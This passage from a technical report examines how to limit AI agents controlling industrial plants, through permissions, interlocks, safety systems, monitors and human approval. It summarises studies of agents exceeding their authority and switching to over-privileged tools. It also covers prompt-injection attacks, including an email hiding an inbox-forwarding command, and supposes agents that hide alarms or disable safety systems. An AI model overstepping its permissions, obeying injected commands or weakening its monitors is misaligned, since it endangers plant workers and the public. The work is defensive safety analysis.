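The strictest separation lets data leave the plant but lets no commands in. CISA and its partners recommend designs that push data out of the plant's network, so that an AI system outside doesn't need lasting access to it. Where data goes on to business networks, they advise one-way transfer. Their example is a system that predicts when equipment will need maintenance and can only read the plant's data. An error in such a system can't move a valve, though a person may still act on a bad forecast. The system can only report and recommend, and it can't request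 a missing reading because the plant decides what to send.

### Reading widely and writing narrowly

Least privilege is harder to apply to reading than to acting. Taking away an agent's permission to start a pump removes one risk and usually leaves the others unchanged. If the agent loses access to the maintenance records, it can no longer leak them, but other risks can increase because it then chooses its actions with less information. Saltzer and Schroeder were writing about stored information, where unauthorised reading is itself a harm, whereas most of the physical danger in a plant comes from commands.

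Even careful designers can remove decisive context without noticing. *PRISM* measures how necessary a tool is by removing it and checking how much the probability of completing the task falls. Suppose engineers tested the waterworks agent this way, and the standby pump was open for repair in one run out of 1,000. Removing access to the permits would lower the success rate by at most 0.1 percentage points, so the permits would look almost useless. If the engineers weighted each failure by the damage it could do, the permits would look much more useful.

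One option is to give the agent access to permits, shift logs, drawings and years of readings, but let it send only a few commands. This suits the pump example, where reading more might have helped and a single command caused the harm. The approach has two drawbacks.

Giving an AI system access to a plant's data can seriously compromise confidentiality. CISA and its partners list network diagrams, equipment inventories and safety documents among the data that attackers value most, and these stay useful to attackers for years. Even short-lived measurements such as pressure and flow can reveal how a plant operates, and a model trained on them may retain them. The agencies advise owners not to share sensitive data with AI models, especially those hosted by outside companies. An agent with wide access may also collect far more data than it needs. Cao, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization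 Drift in LLM Agents*, gave agents 648 tasks that each had a permitted route and a tempting unauthorised shortcut. Agents most often overstepped early in the task, by gathering too much data.

The other drawback is greater exposure to planted facts and hidden commands. *Evaluating Privilege Usage of Agents with Real-World Tools* (2026) reports attacks on agents built on four language models. The attacks succeeded 90.55 percent of the time against agents that chose each step as they went, and 79.05 percent against agents that planned first. These figures describe agents under attack, not ordinary use.

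Parkinson and colleagues would restrict combinations instead of single permissions. Following an existing rule of thumb, they forbid an agent to have all three of these in one session:

- input from untrusted sources;
- sensitive data;
- the power to change things or send data out.

As an agent comes closer to the forbidden combination, further permissions become more expensive. The system multiplies their price by

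s = 1 / (1 − k/3)

where k is how many of the three the agent has had since the session began. The factor is 1.5 for one and 3 for two, and the third is unavailable at any price. A property counts until the session ends, even if the agent has given up the permission, because what it has read stays in its context.

Under this rule, an agent that can start pumps at the waterworks could read either the confidential network diagram or the emails from outside contractors, but not both. Without the diagram, it may not know that a valve serves a hospital, and without the emails, it may not know that a crew is on its way.

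The choice is easier if staff sort sources by who can write to them. Gauges and signed permits are harder to falsify than email. Limiting what a source can influence also helps. Yan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *PROVISO*, start from the idea that material an agent reads may supply details, such as the amount on an invoice, but may not change the objective or determine who gets the money. They trained a program to use this distinction when choosing between a proposed action and an alternative, such as a refusal. In four sets of security tests, no competing defence beat it on both security and usefulness.

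That idea would protect against an email that tells the agent to open every valve, but not against the contractor's false report that the pump repair is finished. The report gives no orders, and the plant's own staff set the objective of keeping up the pressure.

### Permissions for the pump agent

The table lists cautious permissions for the agent in the pump example. Originally, the agent could read only the pressure, the flow and the pumps' status, and it could start either pump at any time.

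| Kind | Permission | Setting | Would it have prevented the accident? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read | Pressure, flow and pump status | Always | No, they gave no sign that the pump was open |
| Read | Maintenance permits | Always | Only if the crew's permit had been in the database |
| Read | Shift log | Always | Only if somebody had written about the job |
| Recommend | Starting the standby pump | Always | No, unless the agent had to wait for an answer |
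| Act | Changing the duty pump's speed | Within a fixed range and rate | No, that pump was already at full output |
| Act | Starting the standby pump | Only if staff have released it for the current shift | Yes, if somebody looked at the pump first |
| Act | Changing its own permissions | Never | No, it already had the permission it used |

Letting the agent read more records, the most obvious improvement, would not have been enough, because the permit was on a clipboard. Most mechanisms for controlling commands would not have been enough either. The agent used its own identity, its permission was valid, its task was still in progress, and any sensible list of allowed commands would have included "start the standby pump". A check at every call would have confirmed all this and allowed the command.

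Removing the start command altogether would have prevented the accident. But if the pump is open on one occasion in 1,000, removing the command would also block the other 999 starts, which the town needs, or leave them to an operator. The release for each shift keeps the command available most of the time but requires an inspection every shift. With three shifts a day, that is 1,095 inspections a year for one pump, or about 37 hours of work if each takes two minutes.

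### Do agents stay within their authority?

Research on agents' permissions has grown quickly in 2026, but almost all of it concerns office work and software, often in simulation. None of the experiments described here involved a physical plant.

*Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (2026) tested four models on 286 tasks based on real incidents, with three kinds of surrounding software and two levels of reasoning effort. The agents exceeded their authority in 19.2 percent of the tasks people had delegated to them. More reasoning didn't consistently reduce overstepping. Ordinary pressures in the situation caused more of it than instructions planted by an attacker did, which suggests that defences against attackers alone would miss much of the problem.

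In the tests by Cao and colleagues, agents could usually have avoided crossing a boundary, since at least one run reached the goal without doing so for 86.18 percent of the tasks. Some software that guides an agent's steps appeared to reduce overstepping, but agents using it also completed far fewer tasks without crossing a boundary, so the lower rate was not an improvement.

Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026), in *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, examined how agents choose between tools in 544 simulated scenarios. In each, an agent had three tools with modest privileges and three with excessive ones, and any of the six could do the job. Six of the eleven models used an excessive tool in more than 30 percent of the scenarios. The models with the lowest rates, including Claude 4.6 Sonnet and GPT-5.2, did so in fewer than 10 percent. Rates were often highest for infrastructure tasks such as repairing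 servers, where DeepSeek-v3.2 reached 46.4 percent.

When a modest tool returned a temporary connection error, many agents switched to a more powerful one instead of retrying or using another modest tool. GPT-5.2 chose an excessive tool immediately in only 5 scenarios, but in 13 more after trying one modest tool and in another 35 after trying two. Instructions to prefer modest tools had only a limited effect after such errors. Additional training worked better and largely preserved the models' other abilities. Agents in a plant would meet similar faults, such as a radio link that drops out or a valve that responds late. A plant can also avoid the problem by not giving the agent the powerful tool.

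### Do permission systems help?

The most detailed results come from Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*. Progent is a program that checks every tool call against a list of rules, which a language model writes for each task and updates as the agent works. In their example, a user asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in an email from Alice. It goes through these steps:

1. At first, the rules allow only a search for that email.
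2. The list asks for a summary of recent emails, posted to the user's chat account. The language model proposes rules for reading emails and posting messages. These widen the agent's permissions, so they need approval.
3. The agent looks up the user's account name. The rules now allow messages only to that account. This narrows the permissions, so it takes effect automatically.
4. One of the emails contains a hidden command to forward the whole inbox to a stranger. No rule allows the agent to send email, so Progent blocks the attempt, and the agent finishes the summary.

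Ordinary logic software, not a language model, checks whether a proposed change widens or narrows the permissions. An attacker who manipulates the language model can therefore get it to propose a new permission, but the permission won't take effect without approval.

Progent cut the share of successful attacks from 39.9 to 1.0 percent on AgentDojo, a standard test with planted instructions, and from 70.3 to 3.9 percent on a second test, ASB. The agents still completed about as many tasks as before. In these tests, Shi and colleagues automatically approved every request for wider permissions, to imitate a careless user. When a person reviewed the rules instead, no attack on AgentDojo succeeded, and only 6 percent of changes to the rules needed approval.

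Progent's set-up for AgentDojo also let the agent read more freely than it could write, by always allowing common tools that only read non-sensitive data. A cruder defence that removed whole tools before the task began did worse, because it blocked some tools the agent needed and left others fully open to misuse.

Language models don't always write good rules, however. *Do Coding Agents Understand Least-Privilege Authorization?* asked models to list the file permissions that each of 120 computing tasks required. Leading models often left out permissions the task needed and also granted sensitive ones it didn't. More reasoning only made each model more consistent in its own kind of error. Models did better when they first worked through the task to list every permission it might need, then reviewed each one. This two-step method reduced successful attacks on all the models tested, and raised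 success on sensitive tasks by up to 15.8 percent for those that had granted too little.

Omitting a needed permission would matter more in a plant than in coding. If a coding agent lacks a permission, its task fails and somebody fixes the rule. If an agent in a plant lacks permission to reopen a valve, the omission may go unnoticed until the pressure is falling.

Progent's results also provide little evidence about honest mistakes, since they measure how often an attacker succeeds. A language model told to "Keep the pressure up" would almost certainly write a rule that allows the standby pump to start.

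### Allowed in general, wrong now

On two mornings at the waterworks, the pressure falls, the duty pump runs at full output and the screen shows the standby pump as available. On one of those mornings, the standby pump is open, and starting it would cause an accident. The agent sends the same command with the same details both times. A rule that considers only the agent, the command and the details must either allow the command both times and let the accident happen, or block it both times and leave the town short of water on the ordinary morning.

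Rules can also take the situation into account, an approach security engineers call attribute-based access control. For example, the waterworks could allow a pump to start only if the database contains no open permit for it. This rule distinguishes the two mornings if the crew's permit is in the database. If the permit is on a clipboard, the rule produces the same result both mornings, because no rule can distinguish situations that look identical in its data.

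Adjusting permissions to how far the system trusts the agent doesn't solve this either. Shi, Du and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, a survey of agent security, observe that an agent keeps its permissions even when its picture of the world has become wrong. They propose allowing an action only if

T / R ≥ θ

where T is the trust in the agent's information and intentions, R is the risk of the action and θ is a safety margin. An agent that had just read an email from a stranger would get a low T and might have to ask a person before acting. In the pump example, every gauge worked, the data came from the plant's own controller and the goal was legitimate. T would have been high on both mornings. A high enough R for starting any pump would stop the agent, but again on both.

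The release for each shift works because the pump stays off until somebody has confirmed that it is closed. Under the original rules, the agent could start the pump unless something in the system prevented it, so a missing repair record counted as permission. The crew opened the pump in the afternoon, so any release from that day would have expired by the next morning, and whoever came to renew it would have found the pump in pieces. The release gives less protection in the first hours of the repair. If the afternoon shift had released the pump at two o'clock and the crew had opened it at three, the agent could still have started it until the shift ended, unless somebody remembered to withdraw the release.

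## What can stop a wrong command before it reaches the equipment?

A padlock on the standby pump's power switch would have protected the crew while the agent could still use the afternoon's release. Plants have other barriers that work even if the AI system misunderstands the situation. Some block individual commands, and others act on the process after a bad command goes through.

### Lockout

eCFR's *29 CFR 1910.147*, the US rule on isolating machines before maintenance, defines an energy isolating device as a mechanical device that "physically prevents the transmission or release of energy". A manually operated circuit breaker counts, and so does a valve in a pipe. Push buttons, selector switches and other parts of the control circuit don't. By the same logic, a software entry that forbids the agent to start a pump isn't isolation, because a fault or another command could undo it.

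In lockout, each worker normally fits a personal lock and keeps the key, so nobody can restore the power until everyone has finished. The lock stays on overnight and needs no handover note. But it only works if somebody fits it, and nobody had locked pump A's valves on Piper Alpha. Lockout also can't protect equipment that has to stay in service, such as the valve on the firefighters' main.

### Interlocks

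An interlock blocks an action that could start a hazard, whether an operator or a control system requests it. HSE's *Control systems* distinguishes this from a trip, which returns the process to a safe state after it passes a set limit. An interlock releases by itself when the danger is gone, but a trip should normally stay in force until somebody resets it. At the waterworks, a switch that prevents the pump from starting while its cover is off would be an interlock.

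Interlocks are effective because they respond to the machine's current state. *The Limit Is in the Input, Not the Model* (Taukoor, Wang and Shankararaman, 2026) tested how well language models make the same kind of decision with and without knowing that state. It used 15 pairs of cases in which the same command is safe in one machine state and unsafe in another. For example, "Set pump speed to 45 percent" is allowed if the pump's door is locked and forbidden if it isn't. A model got credit for a pair only if it judged both cases correctly.

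Without the machine state, none of the four small open-weight models could reliably tell safe cases from unsafe ones, even when they had the safety rules. One model allowed every command and got 17 of 50 cases right. Another refused every command and got 33 right, but only because most of the cases were unsafe. With the state as well as the rules, the models got 13, 11, 4 and 0 of the 15 pairs right. A simple program that applied the rules got all 15, although Taukoor and colleagues had used the same rules to define the correct answers. They didn't run any commands on equipment. Larger models might well use the state better.

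The state can also change between the decision and the action. *Execution-Time Validation of Context-Carrying Action Intents in Industrial Cyber-Physical Systems* (D'Agati, Tricomi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a language-model planner that decides to restart a conveyor. While the command waits for confirmation, an operator pauses the line to clear a jam. The command is still well formed, but restarting the conveyor is now dangerous.

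Tests on emulated and physical equipment with software controllers compared several places for a final check. A check that relied on a copy of the plant's state always left a gap. It missed pauses that came between a few milliseconds and more than 100 milliseconds after the planner submitted the command. The gap closed only when the controller itself ran the check in the same cycle that carries out the command, and only for the information that this controller holds.

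One form of the check also refused a command if somebody had paused and restarted the line in the meantime, by comparing a version number that changes with the plant's state. When the number covered the whole plant, unrelated updates could block every valid command, so engineers would have to limit it to the facts that matter for each command. D'Agati and colleagues describe their results as evidence from a prototype and don't claim that the method makes a plant safe.

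### Safety instrumented systems

A safety instrumented system has its own sensors, logic and actuators, and brings the process to a safe state when a limit is crossed, whatever the normal controls command. For example, it might close a tank's inlet valve when the level gets too high. It has to be separate because the normal controls may be causing the rise.

HSE's *Overfill of vapour recovery units* (2023) describes a failure at a petrol storage site without that separation. The control system of a vapour recovery unit failed and left the inlet and outlet valves open. Petrol flowed through the unit and out of its air stack, which risked a major fire and explosion. The overfill protection relied on the same control system and failed with it. The unit's over-temperature protection and emergency shutdown also relied on that system. The notice doesn't mention AI, but an agent with access to such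 a control system could cause an overfill and disable the protection with a single wrong change.

Adding a second copy of the same software doesn't make a system independent, because a fault in the software will be in both copies. *GURU* (2026) cites experience from nuclear plants, where such faults are the main concern about shared causes of failure. The established defence is to use different designs.

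AI can still be useful alongside a safety system. *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (2026) describes a design that uses AI to show operators how leaking hydrogen is likely to spread. A separate emergency shutdown runs on conventional logic, so a fault in the AI can mislead the operators but can't disable the shutdown.

### Simulating a command before it runs

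Software can also try out a command on a model of the plant. Vyas, Gill and colleagues (2026), in *From Detection to Action*, used this method to let language-model agents respond to faults in two simulated plants. One was a mixing plant with four tanks, two pumps and on-off valves, modelled on a laboratory in Hamburg. The other was a chemical reactor that needs constant cooling. The agents worked in steps:

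1. Conventional software detects a fault and identifies it.
2. A planning agent looks up how the plant's equipment, operating states and limits are connected, and chooses a route back to an acceptable state.
3. A second agent chooses the commands, such as which valves to open or what temperature to aim for.
4. A simulation runs those commands with the fault included.
5. Ordinary code checks the result against interlocks, operating limits and the time allowed for recovery. If the plan fails, the agents receive the reason and try again.
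6. If they run out of attempts or time, a conventional safety fallback takes over.

Each of two small, older models faced every fault ten times.

| Simulated plant | Faults | GPT-4.1-mini succeeded | GPT-4o-mini succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixing plant | 5 | 50 of 50 runs | 41 of 50 runs |
| Reactor | 3 | 28 of 30 runs | 23 of 30 runs |

(The paper's totals for the mixing plant are 60 of 60 and 51 of 60, which appear to include ten runs without a fault.)

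GPT-4o-mini never left out a device that the mixing plant needed, but it sometimes switched on others as well. When the main pump was wearing out, it often started that pump although the chosen plan didn't use it, and it succeeded in only 5 of 10 runs. In the reactor, it succeeded in only 4 of 10 runs when the cooling valve was stuck nearly shut, because it kept proposing settings that the simulation rejected. GPT-4.1-mini solved that problem every time, typically after about two corrections. A reactor run counted as a failure if the agents found no acceptable plan and the fallback had to take over, even if the plant kept running, so a failure doesn't mean that the agents caused an accident.

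*A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents* (Vyas, Gill and colleagues, 2026) explains why the same design needs two types of check. Rules can quickly confirm that a valve exists and that the plant may move to the proposed state, but they can't show that a temperature target is out of reach because the cooling is already at its maximum. That requires a simulation, which takes longer. The tutorial says that the language model never has the authority to execute commands, but in practice an approved command goes ahead without a person looking at it, so safety depends heavily on the checks.

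The simulation can test only faults that somebody has modelled, and the experiments assumed that the plant model was accurate. Other software also diagnosed the faults for the agents. Runs took about 33 to 52 seconds on average, which is acceptable for a slow batch process but far too long for a pressure wave. In the pump example, a simulation that modelled the standby pump as intact would have shown the pressure recovering and approved the start.

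### A simple controller in reserve

The Simplex architecture, also known as runtime assurance, lets a complex controller run a process as long as a simpler one is ready to take over. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) describes its three parts: a high-performance controller that nobody has proved safe, a simple controller designed to handle dangerous situations, and a monitor that selects which one is in control. Engineers first used it to test new controllers on safety-critical systems, and have since applied it to aircraft and spacecraft. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) recommends using it alongside testing where engineers can't fully verify a system that learns from data.

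The monitor has to switch to the simple controller early enough for that controller to prevent an accident. Suppose an AI agent controls the inlet of a tank that overflows at 5 metres. The level can rise by 1 centimetre per second, and the inlet valve takes 60 seconds to close, so the level may rise another 60 centimetres after the switch. If the monitor checks the level every 10 seconds, the level may also rise 10 centimetres before the monitor detects the problem, so the monitor has to take control from the agent at 4.3 metres or lower. With a valve that closes in 20 seconds, the agent could keep control up to 4.7 metres.

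The agent's freedom to act therefore depends on how good the backup controller is. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for mobile robots that has several backup controllers. The system chooses one to suit the current conditions, which gives the complex controller more freedom to act.

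At the waterworks, a Simplex monitor that checked only the pressure wouldn't have protected the crew, and the backup controller might have started the open pump itself.

### Monitoring the agent's behaviour

Some monitors try to predict trouble before the agent reaches a limit. In *ProbGuard*, Wang, Poskitt and colleagues (2026) tested one on a simulated household agent built on GPT-4o-mini. The monitor describes the state at each moment with a few yes-or-no facts, such as whether the stove is on and whether the agent is in the kitchen. It learns from 30 recorded runs of a task how often one state leads to another, and uses this to estimate the probability that the agent will stay safe. In the results below, it intervened when the estimate fell below 90 percent.

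| Intervention | Unsafe behaviour | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.6% | 59.4% |
| Stop the agent | 2.6% | 10.4% |
| Warn the agent and let it reconsider | 14.1% | 47.7% |

Stopping the agent prevented most of the unsafe behaviour but also most of the useful work. If the monitor stops the agent while the stove is on, something else has to turn the stove off. Warning the agent allowed more useful work, but the warning is just text added to the agent's instructions, so it works only if the agent follows it.

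The researchers also tested the monitor on driving software that isn't a language model. It raised no false alarms in safe runs at a threshold of 30 percent, but the false alarm rate was 75 percent at a threshold of 50 percent and 100 percent at 70 percent. For the household tasks, a formal guarantee of the monitor's accuracy would have required at least 530 recorded runs instead of 30. Even that guarantee wouldn't cover a danger missing from the monitor's list of facts.

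### Calculating the protection

Engineers call a barrier an independent protection layer if it works even when the cause of the accident and every other barrier have failed. Jahanian (2025), in *SIL Allocation for Mitigation Safety Functions*, gives the standard formula for combining such layers:

accidents per year = initiating events per year × p₁ × p₂ × …

where each p is the probability that one layer fails when the plant needs it.

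In an example with invented but realistic numbers, the ordinary controls on an acid tank let the level rise too far 0.1 times a year, or once in ten years. An alarm sounds, and operators fail to respond correctly 1 time in 10, which is HSE's typical figure. The safety instrumented system then fails 1 time in 100. The result is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.0001 accidents a year, or one in 10,000 years.

Now an AI agent takes over the tank and makes 20 changes a day, or 7,300 a year. If 1 in 1,000 is unsafe, there are 7.3 initiating events a year. The formula gives 7.3 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.0073 accidents a year, or one in 137 years. Accidents are now 73 times as frequent, even though every barrier works as well as before. Restoring the original rate would require interlocks or simulations to stop 72 of every 73 unsafe changes before they reached the process.

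The safety system also has to act more often. IEC 61508, the international standard for electronic safety systems, classes its use as "low demand" if it has to act no more than once a year, and the simple product is meant for this case. Operators still deal with nine out of ten events, so only 0.73 a year reach the safety system and the simple product remains usable. If operators missed one alarm in seven instead of one in ten, the system would exceed the low-demand limit.

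### When the agent also handles the alarms

If the plant lets the same agent respond to the alarms, the missing information that led to the unsafe change may also lead the agent to misread the alarm, for example by attributing it to a faulty level gauge. In the worst case, the agent catches none of its own mistakes and all 7.3 events a year reach the safety system, which puts the safety system in "high demand" use.

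Multiplying 7.3 by 0.01 to get 0.073 accidents a year is no longer right in high demand use, where engineers work with the rate at which the safety system itself fails dangerously. Lundteigen and Rausand explain in *Demand Modes and Performance Measures for Reliability* that the accident rate can't exceed this failure rate.

If a system fails silently λ times a year and staff test it every τ years, it is out of action for an average of λτ/2 of the time. With the earlier figures of a yearly test and a share of 0.01, λ is 0.02, or one silent failure every 50 years. The agent creates a new demand every 50 days on average, so a silent failure usually causes an accident before the next test. It causes only one, because the accident reveals the fault and staff repair it, so the accident rate can't exceed 0.02 a year. If demands come at random times, about 86 percent of silent failures meet one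 before the next test, which gives roughly 0.017 accidents a year. Multiplying the demand rate by 0.01 gives too high a figure because it counts another accident for every further demand until the test.

| Situation | Events that reach the safety system per year | Accidents per year | One accident in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary controls, operators handle alarms | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 10,000 years |
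| Agent in control, operators handle alarms | 0.73 | 0.0073 | 137 years |
| Agent in control and handling alarms | 7.3 | Up to 0.02 | 50 years |
| The same, and the agent has switched off the safety system | 7.3 | 7.3 | 50 days |

Even with the corrected method, the third row is up to 200 times as dangerous as the first. Returning to one accident in 10,000 years would require a safety system that fails dangerously no more than once in that time. In the tables reproduced in *Whitepaper on the topic of how to manage safety instrumented functions* (Lundteigen, Håbrekke and Lee, 2025), this means moving from the lowest of four safety integrity levels to the third. More frequent testing has practical limits. In the paper's gas flare example, a system facing 20 demands a year would need a test about every ten days under the usual low-demand method. Lundteigen, Håbrekke and Lee consider this unrealistic,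 partly because the tests wear out the equipment.

An agent can weaken the operators' layer without replacing it. If it filters the alarms and wrongly hides a fifth of those caused by its own mistakes, operators miss that fifth and a tenth of the rest, or 28 percent in total, and about two events a year reach the safety system. When layers depend on each other, Jahanian recommends fault tree analysis, which traces the combinations of failures that lead to an accident. A missing fact can then appear as a common cause of both the wrong command and the wrong response to the alarm.

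### Where barriers fail

Staff sometimes have to bypass a barrier, for example to test a sensor or to start up a process that briefly exceeds its normal limits. HSE expects plants to authorise, record and review each bypass. If somebody forgets to remove a bypass, the plant's documents still list a barrier that no longer works, and an agent that relies on those documents will overestimate how well the plant is protected. HSE also warns that remote diagnostic connections can alter a safety system's settings. An agent that uses such a connection for maintenance could weaken the barrier meant to contain its mistakes, even if its normal permissions don't include the safety system.

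Barriers also cover only the hazards that their designers considered. The acid tank's safety system responds to a high acid level, but it does not protect a crew working inside the tank. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes a similar gap in self-driving cars. Existing safety filters mainly check that the car avoids collisions and stays on the road, so they may accept a manoeuvre that leaves the car unable to complete its journey.

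A barrier cannot make every process safe just by cutting the power. HSE distinguishes protection that works by cutting the power from protection that must keep working, such as emergency cooling. Emergency cooling depends on electricity and water, so those supplies are part of the safety system and need their own reserves. A Simplex backup for a process that needs such cooling would have to run it, possibly for days.

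Unnecessary trips can be dangerous too. Lundteigen and Rausand give the example of a railway signalling system that shuts down without cause. Staff then direct the trains by hand, and may mistakenly let two onto the same section of track. Restarting a plant after a trip can also create hazards, so an agent that often pushes a process to its limits adds risk even if the safety system works every time.

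## When should the system stop and ask a person, and does approval help?

An agent puts less strain on a plant's safety systems if it asks an operator before making a doubtful change. But every question takes the operator's time and delays the change, so engineers need a way to decide which changes are worth asking about.

### The act-or-ask rule

Let *e* be the chance that the agent's intended action is wrong, *B* the benefit of the right action, *L* the loss from a wrong one, and *C* the cost of asking, including any harm from the delay. Assume for now that asking always leads to the right action. Asking is then worth *B* − *C*, and acting alone is worth on average

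(1 − e) × B − e × L

Acting alone is better only if

e × (B + L) < C

*B* and *L* appear together because a wrong action causes the loss and also forgoes the benefit that asking would have secured.

Suppose, with invented figures, that asking a person costs €500 and restoring the pressure promptly is worth €10,000. If starting an open pump would injure somebody, and that harm is valued at €5 million, the agent should act alone only if *e* is below 500/5,010,000, or about 1 in 10,000. If the worst outcome is €20,000 of damage to the pump, the limit is 500/30,000, or 1 in 60.

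The rule fails if the agent misjudges *e*. If the standby pump is open on one occasion in 1,000, *e* × (*B* + *L*) is about €5,000, ten times the cost of a question, so the agent should ask. But an agent that considers only whether the pump will start, and not whether a maintenance crew might be working on it, might put *e* at 1 in 100,000. The result is then about €50, so the agent starts the pump without asking. Agents' estimates are a weak basis for the rule in any case, since their stated confidence barely distinguished successes from failures in the software experiments by Kaddour and colleagues.

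Engineers can instead set *e* and *L* for each command in advance, using the plant's maintenance history. ASD's ACSC and its partner agencies similarly want designers or operators, not the agent, to decide which actions need human approval. In the pump example, a fixed rule to ask before starting any pump that has stood idle overnight would have made the agent ask, even though it had no reason for suspicion. An operator could then have answered by checking the clipboard.

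Asking a person doesn't help if the harm would occur before they could answer, as with the pressure wave in the water main. Ordinary automation or a safety system has to handle such cases.

### Informed abstention

Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian argue that a well-founded pause is part of doing a task competently. In what they call informed abstention, an agent holds back its next action because a specific condition required by the command isn't met, not because of a general feeling of doubt. The agent names the condition and takes a definite step to resolve it, so the task continues, unlike after a refusal. The table adds waterworks examples to their three types of gap.

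| What is missing | Example | What the agent should do |
|---|---|---|
| A detail the command requires | An instruction to open "the drain valve" at a station that has two | Ask which valve, and state what it will do with the answer |
| Confirmation of the current state | A valve that has reported neither "open" nor "closed" since the last command | Make one limited check, then hand over to a person if the state is still unclear |
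| Approval for a major change | Isolating a zone that includes a hospital | Prepare the command, state its consequences and wait for explicit approval |

Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian would enforce these pauses with a program that intercepts every command, because a model may ignore written instructions or apply them too broadly. A second model, which can't see the agent's reasoning, judges whether the user has approved this particular action. Each pause leaves a record of the blocked command, the unmet condition and the outcome, so staff can tell a sensible pause from a crash.

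In simulated scenarios from human resources and server administration, this design stopped 87.5 to 90.8 percent of hazardous actions, depending on the model. It also fixed most of the excessive caution that a written instruction had caused. GPT-4o completed 22 of the 24 safe scenarios, up from 1 with the written instruction, and Claude Opus 4.6 completed 19, up from 2.

However, somebody has to write down the conditions for each command. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian consider this manageable for a small set of tools but a serious burden for hundreds. In the pump example, the program would have allowed the start command unless engineers had listed "somebody has confirmed that the pump is closed" as a condition.

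### What a useful request contains

A message that reads "Start standby pump? Yes/No" gives the operator no reason to object. A useful request would cover four points:

- **Proposed action:** start the standby pump now to raise the pressure in the main.
- **Facts relied on:** the pressure has been below the limit for four minutes, the duty pump is at full output, and the controller reports the standby pump as available.
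- **Not checked:** whether anyone is working on the standby pump, and when somebody last looked at it.
- **Can it be undone?** The agent can stop the pump within seconds, but nobody can undo an injury.

When a system asks for approval, the operator needs to be able to answer with more than yes or no. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes an Amazon service that lets a person change the details of an action or add context before the agent continues. The paper also states that an agent should resume only after an explicit, recorded decision, so silence wouldn't count as approval.

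Many current requests fall well short of this. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), a paper on agents' access to computer files, found that user review contributed to the problem in 105 of 290 reports. In 31, the request was uninformative, typically because it showed a command but not its effect on the files. For example, a request to run a set-up script looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code the script contains. In 80, users had let the agent go ahead without asking, often to avoid hundreds of requests per session.

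Better requests help, but perhaps less than one would hope. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) examines how people check the work of a web-browsing agent. One task was to compare the price of annual passes to an aquarium with that of day tickets. In six of the attempts, the agent couldn't find the youth price and used an estimate instead. Only three of the six participants noticed.

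The researchers then tested different summaries of finished tasks with 12 people. When the agent's answer was wrong, participants recognized this 39 percent of the time with a flowchart of the agent's steps, and 65 percent of the time with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The comparison is rough because each type of summary was used for different tasks. People often accepted a wrong answer because the steps looked reasonable. In a final study, an interface based on the list helped 12 participants find errors faster but did not meaningfully improve their accuracy. When they missed an error, they were also more confident that the agent was right.

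### How well do people review?

After many requests, people tend to stop paying close attention to what they approve, which Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls approval fatigue. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) lists two further problems. Automation bias leads people to accept a system's suggestion even when it is wrong. Anchoring bias makes them more likely to agree with a decision they see before forming their own view. An operator might therefore do better to see the readings before the agent's proposal.

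Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, approve 97 percent of requests for permission. That proves little by itself, because most requests are probably harmless. Anthropic therefore hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17 percent early in a session to about 5 percent after 50 or more requests.

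An automatic check by an AI model blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 percent. The testers caught only 6 of the 116 commands that the check missed, so adding their judgement to it would have made almost no difference.

Anthropic published these figures to explain why it was making the automatic check the default. The testers also had less reason to be careful than operators do, because they were working in a test environment rather than on their own projects. Most importantly, the commands in the test looked dangerous, while the command in the pump example looks harmless, and an operator might stop it only because they know about the crew. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live infrastructure.

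People also have trouble catching mistakes that have no visible sign. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people did programming tasks with an agent that sometimes introduced a defect. Participants readily recognised the faulty work when a check visibly failed, but when a defect passed the checks, they often missed it and stayed highly confident. Some ran only generic checks, and others found evidence of the defect but misread it. An agent acting on incomplete context tends to make this kind of silent error, because every reading it can show agrees with its plan.

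Reviewers may also lose the skill to judge the work. One person interviewed by Dissanayake and colleagues said their coding skills were "getting rusty" because AI generated everything. The evidence from medicine is firmer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), by Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, compared colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish centres before and after doctors there began using AI to spot growths in the bowel. The share in which doctors found a potentially precancerous growth fell from 28.4 to 22.4 percent. The study was observational, so differences between the patients may explain some of the drop.

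The act-or-ask rule can take imperfect reviewers into account. If a reviewer stops only a share *r* of wrong actions, acting alone is better when

e × r × (B + L) < C

For the €5 million accident, with the pump open on one occasion in 1,000, asking a perfect reviewer saves about €5,000 on average. The saving falls to about €680 if the reviewer catches 13.6 percent of mistakes, and to about €250 if the reviewer catches 5 percent, which is less than the €500 cost of asking. That doesn't make it any safer to start the pump without asking, so the plant needs a different barrier, such as a padlock on the power switch. To find *r* for its own operators, a plant could copy Anthropic's method and occasionally send them a request they should refuse, with the command disabled.

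### Asking less often

If reviewers tire, sending them fewer requests can stop more dangerous actions. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) simulated this with 125 actions by coding agents, many of them deliberately hard to classify. An AI model scored each action's risk, and actions above a chosen score went to a simulated reviewer. The reviewer caught every dangerous action up to a certain number of reviews. After that, each further review lowered the chance of catching one by 2 percentage points, to a minimum of 20 percent.

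| Reviews before the reviewer tires | Best share of actions to send | Dangerous actions that get through at that share | Dangerous actions that get through if the reviewer sees everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
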